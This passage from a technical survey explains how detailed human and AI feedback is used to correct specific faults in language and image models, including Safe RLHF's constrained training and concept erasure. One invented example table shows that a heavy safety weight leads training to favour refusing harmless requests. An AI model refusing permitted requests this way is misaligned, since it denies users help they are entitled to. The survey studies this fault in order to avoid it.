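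The advantage could come from naming the error, locating it, or both. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of location separately, in an experiment where toxicity was the only fault. Training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text, and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Since an automated classifier called Perspective supplied both the training reward and the final score, the result doesn't show how toxic people would find the text.

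Separate rewards also let developers favour one behaviour at the expense of another. When the team raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the share of clauses that its reward model classified as relevant rose from 51% to 64%, but the share of sentences classified as factually sound fell from 82% to 76%. The answers had become shorter and drew less on the reference passages.

### Correcting the faulty words

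Marks show where an error is but don't give the right answer. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked with a model that describes pictures and often mentions things that aren't there. They asked people to rewrite only the wrong parts of about 1,400 responses, which came to an average of 2.65 passages per response. Each original response was then paired with its corrected version for DPO, with the corrected version as the preferred output.

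Because the rest of the text stays the same, the preferred version can't win through a friendlier tone or a better opening sentence. Ordinary DPO still gives every token equal weight, so the team changed how it calculates the probability of a response:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\right].$$

$N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ was 5. In a response with 60 unchanged and 8 corrected tokens, the corrected ones receive 40% of the weight instead of 12%.

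Human annotators looked for invented content in responses to 146 test questions. The share of responses with at least one such error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but corrections didn't cause all of that drop, because the training also included supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of human-labelled questions about pictures.

| Responses with an error | Original model | VQAv2 tuning only | Full method |
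|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

The corrections seem to account for about half the overall gain. They matter most for objects and positions, where the extra question-answering data didn't help. Most of the improvement in numbers came from that data. The added weight on corrected words had a small effect, if any. With ordinary DPO, which doesn't add this weight, the overall rate was 57.5%, a difference of about three responses.

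Yu and colleagues report that 200 corrections brought the error rate about as low as 2,200 overall rankings did, but another project had collected the rankings, so the form of feedback wasn't the only difference. Yu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that the method made the model more trustworthy without making it less helpful. GPT-4 gave the updated model a higher score than the original for conversation (93.1 against 89.3), but lower scores for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7). A model that has learned not to invent objects may describe fewer objects.

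### Marks and labels for pictures

People can't correct a badly drawn hand as easily as a wrong word, but they can point to it. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three people examine each of about 18,000 generated pictures. The annotators clicked on places that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and on any words in the prompt that the picture didn't show correctly. They also scored each picture from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

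A program turned each click into a small disc and averaged the three people's discs into a heatmap. A spot that all three marked has a value of 1, and a spot that only one marked has a value of about 0.33. The researchers trained a model to reduce the squared error in its predictions of the heatmaps and scores. The model also learned to copy the prompt and tag each word that the image didn't match, so if the prompt asked for a yellow cat and the cat came out black, "yellow" should get a tag.

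The model was much better at predicting general plausibility than at naming what was missing. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.69 for plausibility and 0.47 for match to the prompt. It found only about a third of the words people had flagged, and about 39% of its own flags were wrong. The researchers suggest that people's marks for mismatches are noisy, partly because it is unclear where to click when an object is absent.

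Liang and colleagues used only the plausibility score to train an image generator. They chose Muse, which hadn't produced any of the rated pictures, and generated eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts. They kept the best picture for each prompt if its predicted plausibility was above 0.8, and fine-tuned Muse on those. Six people compared the old and new versions on 100 further prompts and found the new one more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. The raters were asked only about plausibility, so a loss of artistic style would have gone unnoticed. Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps only to find and repaint bad regions in finished pictures, and left their use as a training reward to future work.

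The simplest feedback is a single label, good or bad. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, showed that an image model can learn from such labels without pairs or a reward model. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, maximizes

$$\sigma\!\left(w\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\right]\right),$$

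where $w$ is +1 for a good picture and −1 for a bad one. The fraction compares how probable the new and starting models make a single denoising step. $Q_{\text{ref}}$ estimates how far the new model has moved in general, so a good picture earns credit only if it has become more probable by a wider margin than that. The $\sigma$ curve flattens at both ends, which means that training puts little effort into pictures the model has already learned or ones that are far out of reach.

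Human judges preferred the resulting model to the original Stable Diffusion v1-5 in 75% of comparisons, and to a version trained with DPO in 69%. These figures come from 300 responses on 100 prompts. Li and colleagues took the training labels from an existing set of pairwise choices, rather than having each picture labelled on its own, and counted a picture as good if anyone had ever preferred it to another. A picture of a hand with six fingers could therefore count as good if the other picture was worse.

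The label in the formula can be a judgement about one fault rather than a general verdict. For example, a developer could ask whether the hands are correct and use the answers in the same way, although the study didn't test this.

### What each kind of judgement costs and contains

| Feedback | Identifies the fault | Shows where it is | Supplies a better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall comparison | no | no | only the other output |
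| Rule judgement (Glaese and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Marked text (Wu and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Correction (Yu and colleagues) | through the edit | yes | yes |
| Clicks, words and scores (Liang and colleagues) | broadly | yes | no |
| Good-or-bad label (Li and colleagues) | no | no | no |

More detailed feedback usually takes longer to give. Wu and colleagues report that marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65. Comparing four answers to the same question took about as long and gave six pairwise comparisons. They conclude that detailed feedback is no more expensive. That is true per question, but each comparison took about a minute, and their preference model's accuracy of 57.2% suggests that these quicker judgements contained much less usable information. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes, so marking errors was still much faster than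 producing examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Raters also agree more when the question is specific. Wu and colleagues found higher agreement on each kind of error than on overall comparisons, and Glaese and colleagues found the same for rules. The size of the increase depends on the fault. Hosking and colleagues found agreement of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check. For pictures, Liang and colleagues found that all three raters gave the same score in about 25% of cases and were within one point of each other in about 85%. These studies use different measures, so their figures don't show whether pictures are harder to judge than text.

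### Rubrics and AI judges

Newer work often replaces the rater with a language model that marks each output against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs. In the most transparent version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

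$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose the rubric for the question about colds gives 1.0 point for explaining that antibiotics don't work (essential), 0.7 for explaining when to see a doctor (important) and 0.3 for being sympathetic (optional). The curt answer earns 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5, and the friendly one earns 0.3 out of 2.0, or 0.15. But if the friendly answer also explained when to see a doctor, it would score 0.5 as well. A sum with fixed weights can therefore still let sympathy and sound general advice make up for a dangerous falsehood.

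Gunjal and colleagues had better results when they showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 held-out medical prompts from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. A single score avoids the fixed weights, but it no longer shows which fault lowered the reward.

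| Training reward, scored by an AI judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat an overall score, and AI-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones when the AI had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one were barely better than showing the judge a good answer. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training outputs and the HealthBench results, so some of the apparent gain may come from the trained model learning to produce what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. It is harder to explain a smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions this way.

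Rubrics can be useful even when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps in solutions that reach the correct answer.

All this depends on the judge marking each criterion as a person would. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI judges marked answers to 101 professional tasks, one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.77. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests long research reports, found agreement of 0.72 to 0.76 between AI judges and people on the same measure, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. When the judges could also award partial credit, agreement fell by about 20 points. A developer using an AI judge should probably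 ask it yes-or-no questions.

AI judges agree with human experts much more on some criteria than on others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they matched the majority of three human experts 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The judges were also too strict. When experts failed a plan on a criterion, the judges nearly always agreed (89–98%), but they also failed plans that the experts had passed. A reward based on such a judge would penalise most real faults, but also some good work.

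Developers can't find these errors by checking whether several AI judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote rubrics to make them clearer, without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

These four studies tested judges on text. FailureAtlas gives reason for caution with pictures, because its AI judge agreed with people less often about attributes such as colour than about objects. Agreement with people is also a limited standard for faults that people overlook. If crowdworkers accept a confident falsehood, a judge that always agrees with them will accept it too.

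## Correcting faults in image models while leaving the rest alone

Training an image model to correct one fault can make its pictures worse in other ways. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured this damage in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, where they tried to make Stable Diffusion v1.5 follow prompts more closely. They wrote 2,700 simple prompts that specified a number, a colour, a background or some combination, such as "two green dogs in a city". The model generated about 27,000 pictures, and human labellers marked each one good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt. Counting was the main weakness, with labellers accepting 34% of the counting pictures, compared with 70% for colours.

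The team trained a reward model on these labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and then fine-tuned the image model to reduce

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x,z)\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $z$ its prompt and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns to the picture. The first term makes the model more likely to repeat its own pictures, in proportion to their reward, so a picture with a reward of 0.9 has three times the weight of one with 0.3. The second term continues ordinary training on pictures from the web, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

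The team added the kinds of data one at a time to see what each contributed. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better.

| Training data | FID | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled pictures | 26.59 | 0.69 |
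| The same, plus 16,000 unlabelled generated pictures | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus 625,000 pretraining pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled pictures alone nearly doubled the FID (lower is better). Adding the extra data eliminated more than three quarters of that increase, and the reward rose instead of falling. However, the reward scores come from the same reward model that guided the training.

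Human votes are more convincing evidence. Nine raters compared the final model with the original on each of 120 prompts, half of which named objects absent from the labelled data. On half of the prompts, at least seven of the nine preferred the final model's match to the prompt. The original did slightly better on image quality, winning 15% of the comparisons to the final model's 10%. Lee and colleagues also noticed garish colours, duplicated objects and less variety. They suspect that oversaturated pictures had been rated well in the training data, which is plausible because the labellers were mainly judging object counts, colours and backgrounds.

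The team also tested using the reward model to select pictures instead of fine-tuning the image model. For each prompt, the original model generated 16 pictures, and the reward model picked the best four. Against four random pictures from the same model, the selected pictures won at least seven of the nine votes on 46% of prompts, with no loss of quality. The fine-tuned model matched prompts somewhat better than this selection did (20% to 10%) but lost clearly on quality (3% to 20%). A developer able to generate four times as many pictures could therefore get most of the improvement without risking a regression.

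### Training directly on people's choices

Selection needs a reward model, and there may not be a reliable one for a fault such as a deformed hand. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to image generation so that it doesn't need one. Ordinary DPO compares the probabilities of two complete outputs. For an image, that would take more than 100 GB of memory, because it means storing the calculations for 20 to 50 denoising steps at about 6 GB each.

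Their method, D3PO, updates the model on one denoising step at a time. With $w$ for the preferred picture and $l$ for the other, the loss at each step is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right).$$

People can judge only the finished pictures, because the early stages are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the corresponding step towards the other. This assumption is crude, because if a hand goes wrong at step 15 of 20, the training also discourages the 14 good steps before it.

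The researchers tested D3PO on hands with a single prompt, "1 hand". In each of five epochs, they generated 1,000 pictures, labelled each one deformed or normal by eye, and updated the model, making about 5,000 judgements in total. For unsafe content, they used suggestive prompts such as "provocative art" and ran ten epochs of 1,000 pictures, with one person labelling and a second checking. A third test covered how well pictures matched their prompts. In each of ten epochs, 16 people compared pairs of pictures for 4,000 prompts, making about 40,000 comparisons in total.

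Yang and colleagues report far fewer deformed hands and consistently safe pictures by the end of training, though they plot these rates without giving the numbers. With Anything v5, a model that draws anime characters, the share of deformed bodies fell quickly and then levelled off. In a test of how well pictures matched 300 prompts, raters favoured D3PO's pictures in 55.7% of cases, compared with 18.7% for Lee and colleagues' method and 14.7% for the original model.

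None of these experiments measured what else changed, and results from the prompt "1 hand" reveal little about how well the model would draw hands in a wedding portrait. D3PO also has a weaker safeguard against drift than ordinary DPO, because the updated model becomes the new reference after every epoch. The loss limits how far the model moves within an epoch, but it doesn't directly limit how far the model ends up from the original after ten epochs.

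### Limiting the change to the faulty region

If only the hand in an image is wrong, training can penalise changes to the rest of the image. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) adds this penalty to DRaFT, an earlier method that trains an image model directly on a reward model's score. The reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, then trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the image model's weights. Xing and colleagues traced it through only the last two of 50 steps to save computation, and they trained only LoRA weights.

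DRaFT itself has no term that keeps the new picture close to the old one. In one example, the original model drew a coffee mug with garbled lettering, and after DRaFT training the mug had no lettering at all. The artifact score had improved, but a user who wanted words on the mug would be worse off. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes a similar problem with a DRaFT-like method. The developers trained their generator on the 2,000 prompts where it scored lowest and found that the reward model sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures. They addressed this by stopping training early.

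Focus-N-Fix changes the objective instead. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a prompt $c$ and draws random noise $x_T$.
2. The original model turns the noise into a reference picture, $\hat I_0$.
3. A separate predictor marks the faulty region of $\hat I_0$. The resulting mask, $M(\hat I_0)$, is 1 at every faulty pixel and 0 everywhere else.
4. The model in training turns the same noise and prompt into a new picture, $\hat I$.
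5. The reward model scores the new picture, and the program adjusts the LoRA weights to increase

$$r(\hat I,c)\;-\;\beta\,\big\lVert (1-M(\hat I_0))\odot(\hat I_0-\hat I)\big\rVert_F .$$

The first term is the reward. In the second, $\odot$ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel, so $1-M$ removes any change inside the faulty region. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, squares the remaining changes, adds them up and takes the square root. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily those changes are penalized. The two pictures have to start from the same noise, because different noise would give a different composition and comparing their pixels would be meaningless.

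Suppose a picture has four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and only the top right one is faulty:

$$\hat I_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat I=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.3\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new picture differs from the old one by 0.5 at the top right, 0.3 at the bottom left and 0.4 at the bottom right. The mask removes the top-right difference, and the norm of the other two is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. With a reward of 0.90 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the objective is 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80. Suppose another version changes only the faulty pixel and has a reward of 0.85. Its penalty is zero, so its objective is higher, at 0.85, even though DRaFT would have chosen the first version.

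The values of $\beta$ used in practice are much smaller because real pictures have so many pixels. Xing and colleagues used 0.001 for artifacts and 0.0005 for sexual content. If every colour value in a 512 × 512 picture changed by 0.1, the norm of the change would be about 89, and with a $\beta$ of 0.001 the penalty would be about 0.09.

Xing and colleagues generated the masks automatically. For artifacts, they used the heatmap predictor that Liang and colleagues had trained on human clicks. For sexual content, they had only a classifier that scores the whole image, so they calculated which pixels affected its score most. In both cases they kept the regions with the highest values and enlarged them slightly. The masks are needed only during training, so generating images afterwards takes no extra computation.

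### How people rated the corrected pictures

Xing and colleagues ran one study on artifacts and another on over-sexualization, where pictures are much more sexual than the prompt calls for. Each study used 100 prompts on which Stable Diffusion v1.4 had gone wrong. For each prompt, 11 online raters compared the original picture with a corrected one. The researchers counted the corrected picture as better or worse only if the votes differed by a margin of three.

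Two of the rival methods steer the model while it generates an image and leave its weights unchanged. Reward guidance adjusts the unfinished image towards a higher reward at each step, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers it away from unsafe content. The researchers also made a version of reward guidance that acts only inside a mask.

The study on artifacts, which left out Safe Latent Diffusion, gave these results:

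| Method | Artifacts: improved | Artifacts: worse | Match to the prompt: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Reward guidance | 28% | 21% | 22% |
| Reward guidance with mask | 24% | 21% | 15% |

DRaFT and Focus-N-Fix repaired about the same number of pictures, but DRaFT did more damage. Out of 100 pictures, DRaFT worsened the artifacts in 23 and the match to the prompt in 23, while Focus-N-Fix worsened each in only seven.

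The study on sexual content is less flattering to Focus-N-Fix:

| Method | Sexual content: improved | Sexual content: worse | Match or artifacts: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Reward guidance with mask | 51% | 6% | 27% |
| Reward guidance | 48% | 3% | 42% |

Xing and colleagues describe their method as causing little or no degradation, yet 26 of the 100 pictures became worse in match, artifacts or both. The average scores for match and artifacts changed by only 0.004 and 0.042 on a scale from −1 to 1, presumably because other pictures improved. Reward guidance made 27% of pictures worse with a mask and 42% without one. This suggests that most of the protection comes from the mask, whether or not the developer changes the weights.

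Focus-N-Fix also kept the pictures much closer to the originals. LPIPS, an automated measure of visible difference that is zero for identical pictures, averaged 0.59 after DRaFT training against sexual content and 0.18 after Focus-N-Fix. This is partly by design, because the team picked $\beta$ to keep LPIPS below 0.2. For sexual content, they picked it using all 419 evaluation prompts, including the 100 that raters later judged, so the human study was not strictly a held-out test. However, tuning a single number is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 26% versus 52%.

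Every prompt in these studies had produced a faulty picture, so the votes don't show what happened to pictures that were fine to begin with. To test that, Xing and colleagues used the models trained against sexual content to generate four pictures for each of 1,632 general prompts, then used an automated scorer to measure how well the pictures matched the prompts. Scores fell significantly less with Focus-N-Fix than with DRaFT on basic prompts, on perspective, and on properties and positioning (for example, a red box next to a blue box). According to the paper's introduction, this kind of training can also harm counting, but the researchers don't report a significant advantage for Focus-N-Fix there, so the evidence is better for spatial position than for counting.

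### Faults without a location, and newer models

A mask works for a sixth finger because the finger is in a specific part of the picture. It is much less useful when something is missing. If the prompt includes a cat but the picture doesn't, it's unclear which pixels the mask should cover, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method will repair only some such mismatches. Style and overall beauty belong to the whole picture, so the mask would have to cover everything, which would make the penalty zero and the method the same as DRaFT. A mask also can't cover the surplus of men that Sagar and colleagues found, because that surplus is a pattern across many pictures.

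The predictor's mistakes also matter. If it misses the sixth finger, that finger lies outside the mask, and the training penalises the model for removing it.

The studies also do not show that one model can be repaired for both artifacts and sexual content. Xing and colleagues tuned separate models for the two faults. They suggest that the faults could be treated one after the other because each repair changes so little else, but they report no test of whether the second repair would undo the first.

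All the human ratings are of pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which the researchers chose partly because it readily produces unsafe pictures from innocent prompts. They also show example pictures from a later model, SDXL, but without human ratings. The method may help less with a newer generator that has fewer obvious faults, and the masks would have to pick out subtler errors.

Two methods for more recent generators pursue the same aim without changing the model's weights, so switching them off restores the original behaviour exactly. *DIAMOND* (2026) corrects a picture during generation whenever a detector finds signs of an artifact. *RewardFlow* (2026) applies several rewards at each denoising step, including one for particular regions of the picture, and its developers tested it on Flux and on a generator that uses Qwen. Both methods have to run their corrections for every picture.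 DIAMOND also needs its detector for every picture, whereas Focus-N-Fix needs its predictor only during training.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that changes the model's weights. The paper reports that, on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1-dev, the method reduced the artifacts that reward training tends to cause. But it applies to the whole image, so it doesn't replace a mask when the background needs to stay the same.

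### What concept erasure removes besides its target

Developers who never want a model to draw a certain thing can try to remove the concept altogether. *Concept erasure* changes a model so that it no longer draws, say, cats, or pictures in the style of Van Gogh. The ideal result is a model that has lost only cats. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion and asked for related things that should have survived, such as a tiger after the removal of "cat". CLIP judged whether each picture showed the right thing. These are the averages for ten erased objects and others that look like them:

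| Erasure method | Erased object still recognised | Similar objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% |

UCE did little harm to similar objects, but it often failed to remove its target. The other four methods all lowered scores on similar objects by about 20 points, and the most thorough of them did no more harm than the least thorough. The losses were larger for artists' styles. After Receler removed one painter, CLIP recognised the style of similar painters in 22.8% of pictures, down from 69.0%.

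Since CLIP could be wrong about subtle differences, Amara and colleagues also asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of pictures of things that the erasure was meant to spare. The participants preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. The original's lead was smaller for how well the pictures matched the prompt. UCE therefore looks worse to people than the CLIP figures suggest.

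A second benchmark showed heavier losses. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used 5,056 prompts that combine an object with a size, a colour and a material, such as "a small red wooden car". Accuracy on concepts that should have been preserved fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, according to CLIP, and three other automated judges gave similar figures. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the erased one. For example, after any of the methods removed "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair.

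Erasure also moved attributes from one object to another. When a model with "bench" erased was asked for a wooden bench and a bird, it drew a wooden bird. Across many prompts, Saha and colleagues found this error in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure. The prompt still contains the word "wooden" after the bench is erased, and their maps of the model's attention show the word's influence shifting to the bird.

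These results carry over only loosely to repairing hands or artifacts. Saha and colleagues write that they concentrated on methods that calculate new weights directly, and that fine-tuning methods may have other side effects. Yet they include ESD, which Amara and colleagues describe as a fine-tuning method, and its losses were about as large as those of most other methods. Side effects still depend on the choice of method. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers erased each of 13 concepts in turn and generated pictures of the other 12. Gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with the remaining concepts. In one example, removing "Van Gogh" also affected pictures of churches.

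A developer can try to prevent such losses with a *retain set*, a list of concepts that the erasure should leave intact. When Amara and colleagues erased the concept of a cat, they found that unrelated entries such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent distortions in pictures of similar animals. Entries such as "tiger" and "panther" helped, but the more of them the team added, the more often the cat reappeared in the model's pictures.

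Removing a concept together with its synonyms worked better than removing a single concept. Pictures of similar objects averaged 78.3% after the former and 71.9% after the latter on an automated score where higher means fewer visible distortions. The score was 71.4% when the team removed two unrelated concepts together.

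## Training against several faults at once

Xing and colleagues repaired artifacts in one copy of their image model and sexual content in another. A developer who wants both repairs in a single model has to decide how training should handle a change that helps one behaviour and harms the other. Some projects add the rewards together, and some limit one fault while improving something else. Others mix training data for several faults, or train a separate adapter for each fault and merge them afterwards.

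### Adding the rewards together

The simplest approach gives each behaviour its own reward model and trains on a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score for behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Wu and colleagues combined relevance, accuracy and completeness this way, and a higher weight on relevance cost them some accuracy. The formula allows such trades by design. It also needs weights that suit the reward models, whose scores have no common scale.

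Suppose each of a chatbot's answers gets a helpfulness reward $R$ and a *cost* $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training maximizes $R-\nu C$, where $\nu$ is the weight on safety. The last three columns of this invented example give $R-\nu C$ for three values of $\nu$.

| Request and response (invented) | $R$ | $C$ | $\nu=0.5$ | $\nu=1.2$ | $\nu=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
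| Dangerous request, complies | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Dangerous request, declines | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Harmless request, answers | 3 | −2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Harmless request, declines | 0 | −4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8 |

With a weight of 0.5, training favours helping with the dangerous request. With a weight of 2, it favours refusing the harmless one, a fault called *over-refusal*, because the sum keeps rewarding extra safety when the answer is already safe. With a weight of 1.2, training favours the right response to both, but the developer has to find that weight by trial and error, and the best value can change as the model changes.

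Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tried seven values of the weight $\nu$, from 0.01 to 100, on a small language model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their gains were smaller than those from the paper's proposed alternative.

### Limiting harm while improving helpfulness

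That method, Safe RLHF, maximizes the helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or self-harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another more often on helpfulness (69.0%) and harmlessness (66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

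The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks. With $h$ for the more harmful answer in a pair and $o$ for the other, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(h)-C(o)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_o\,C(o)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer that the crowdworkers marked unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. An ordinary reward has no meaningful zero, so a limit on it would be arbitrary, but here zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

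If $\tau$ is the limit, training looks for

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\tau\big).$$

At any one moment this is still a weighted sum. The difference is that the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, moves during training:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\tau\big).$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the average cost is two points above the limit, $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.08 and $\lambda$ becomes about 1.08. $\lambda$, the weight on safety, keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit. When the cost drops below the limit, the weight falls and helpfulness counts for more in training.

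Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and ran three rounds of training. They set $\tau$ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the prompt set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

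People also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model scored 364 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. This is good evidence that one model improved in both ways, because people made both the training judgements and the final ones. But much of the evaluation set came from safety categories and red-team attacks, so the gain in helpfulness may not carry over to requests about cooking or spreadsheets.

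The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost of answers. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, which meets the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. All 14 kinds of harm also share one cost, so a drop in answers that help with theft could offset a rise in answers that encourage self-harm.

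Later work tries to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including one that requires the limit to hold with high probability and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that handles several harmlessness limits at once, so a developer could set separate limits for toxicity and privacy. Any limit still depends on accurate judgements of harm. When classifying test answers as safe or unsafe, the cost models in Safe RLHF were wrong about 4% to 15% of them, depending on the round.

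### Mixing training data for several goals

A developer can also leave the rewards separate and mix the training examples. If a share $p_k$ of the examples concerns fault $k$, the average loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_k p_k\,L_k(\theta),$$

so the shares act as weights whether or not anyone meant them to. With 900 examples about hands and 100 about gender balance, hands count nine times as much, as long as the two losses are of similar size. Nothing in the formula stops one behaviour from getting worse while the others improve.

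Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion v2 on three goals together. Three automated systems supplied the rewards:

- For general preference, they used ImageReward, a reward model that another team had trained on 137,000 human comparisons.
- For composition, an object detector looked for every object in prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado", and the reward was its average confidence.
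- For skin tone, a classifier sorted 16 pictures of the same prompt into four groups.

With $q_a$ for the share of pictures in group $a$, the skin-tone reward is

$$-\sqrt{\sum_{a}\left(q_a-\tfrac14\right)^2}.$$

The reward is about −0.87 if all 16 pictures fall into one group, −0.5 if they split evenly between two, and 0 if they split evenly among all four. It can reflect this imbalance because it is calculated over the whole batch.

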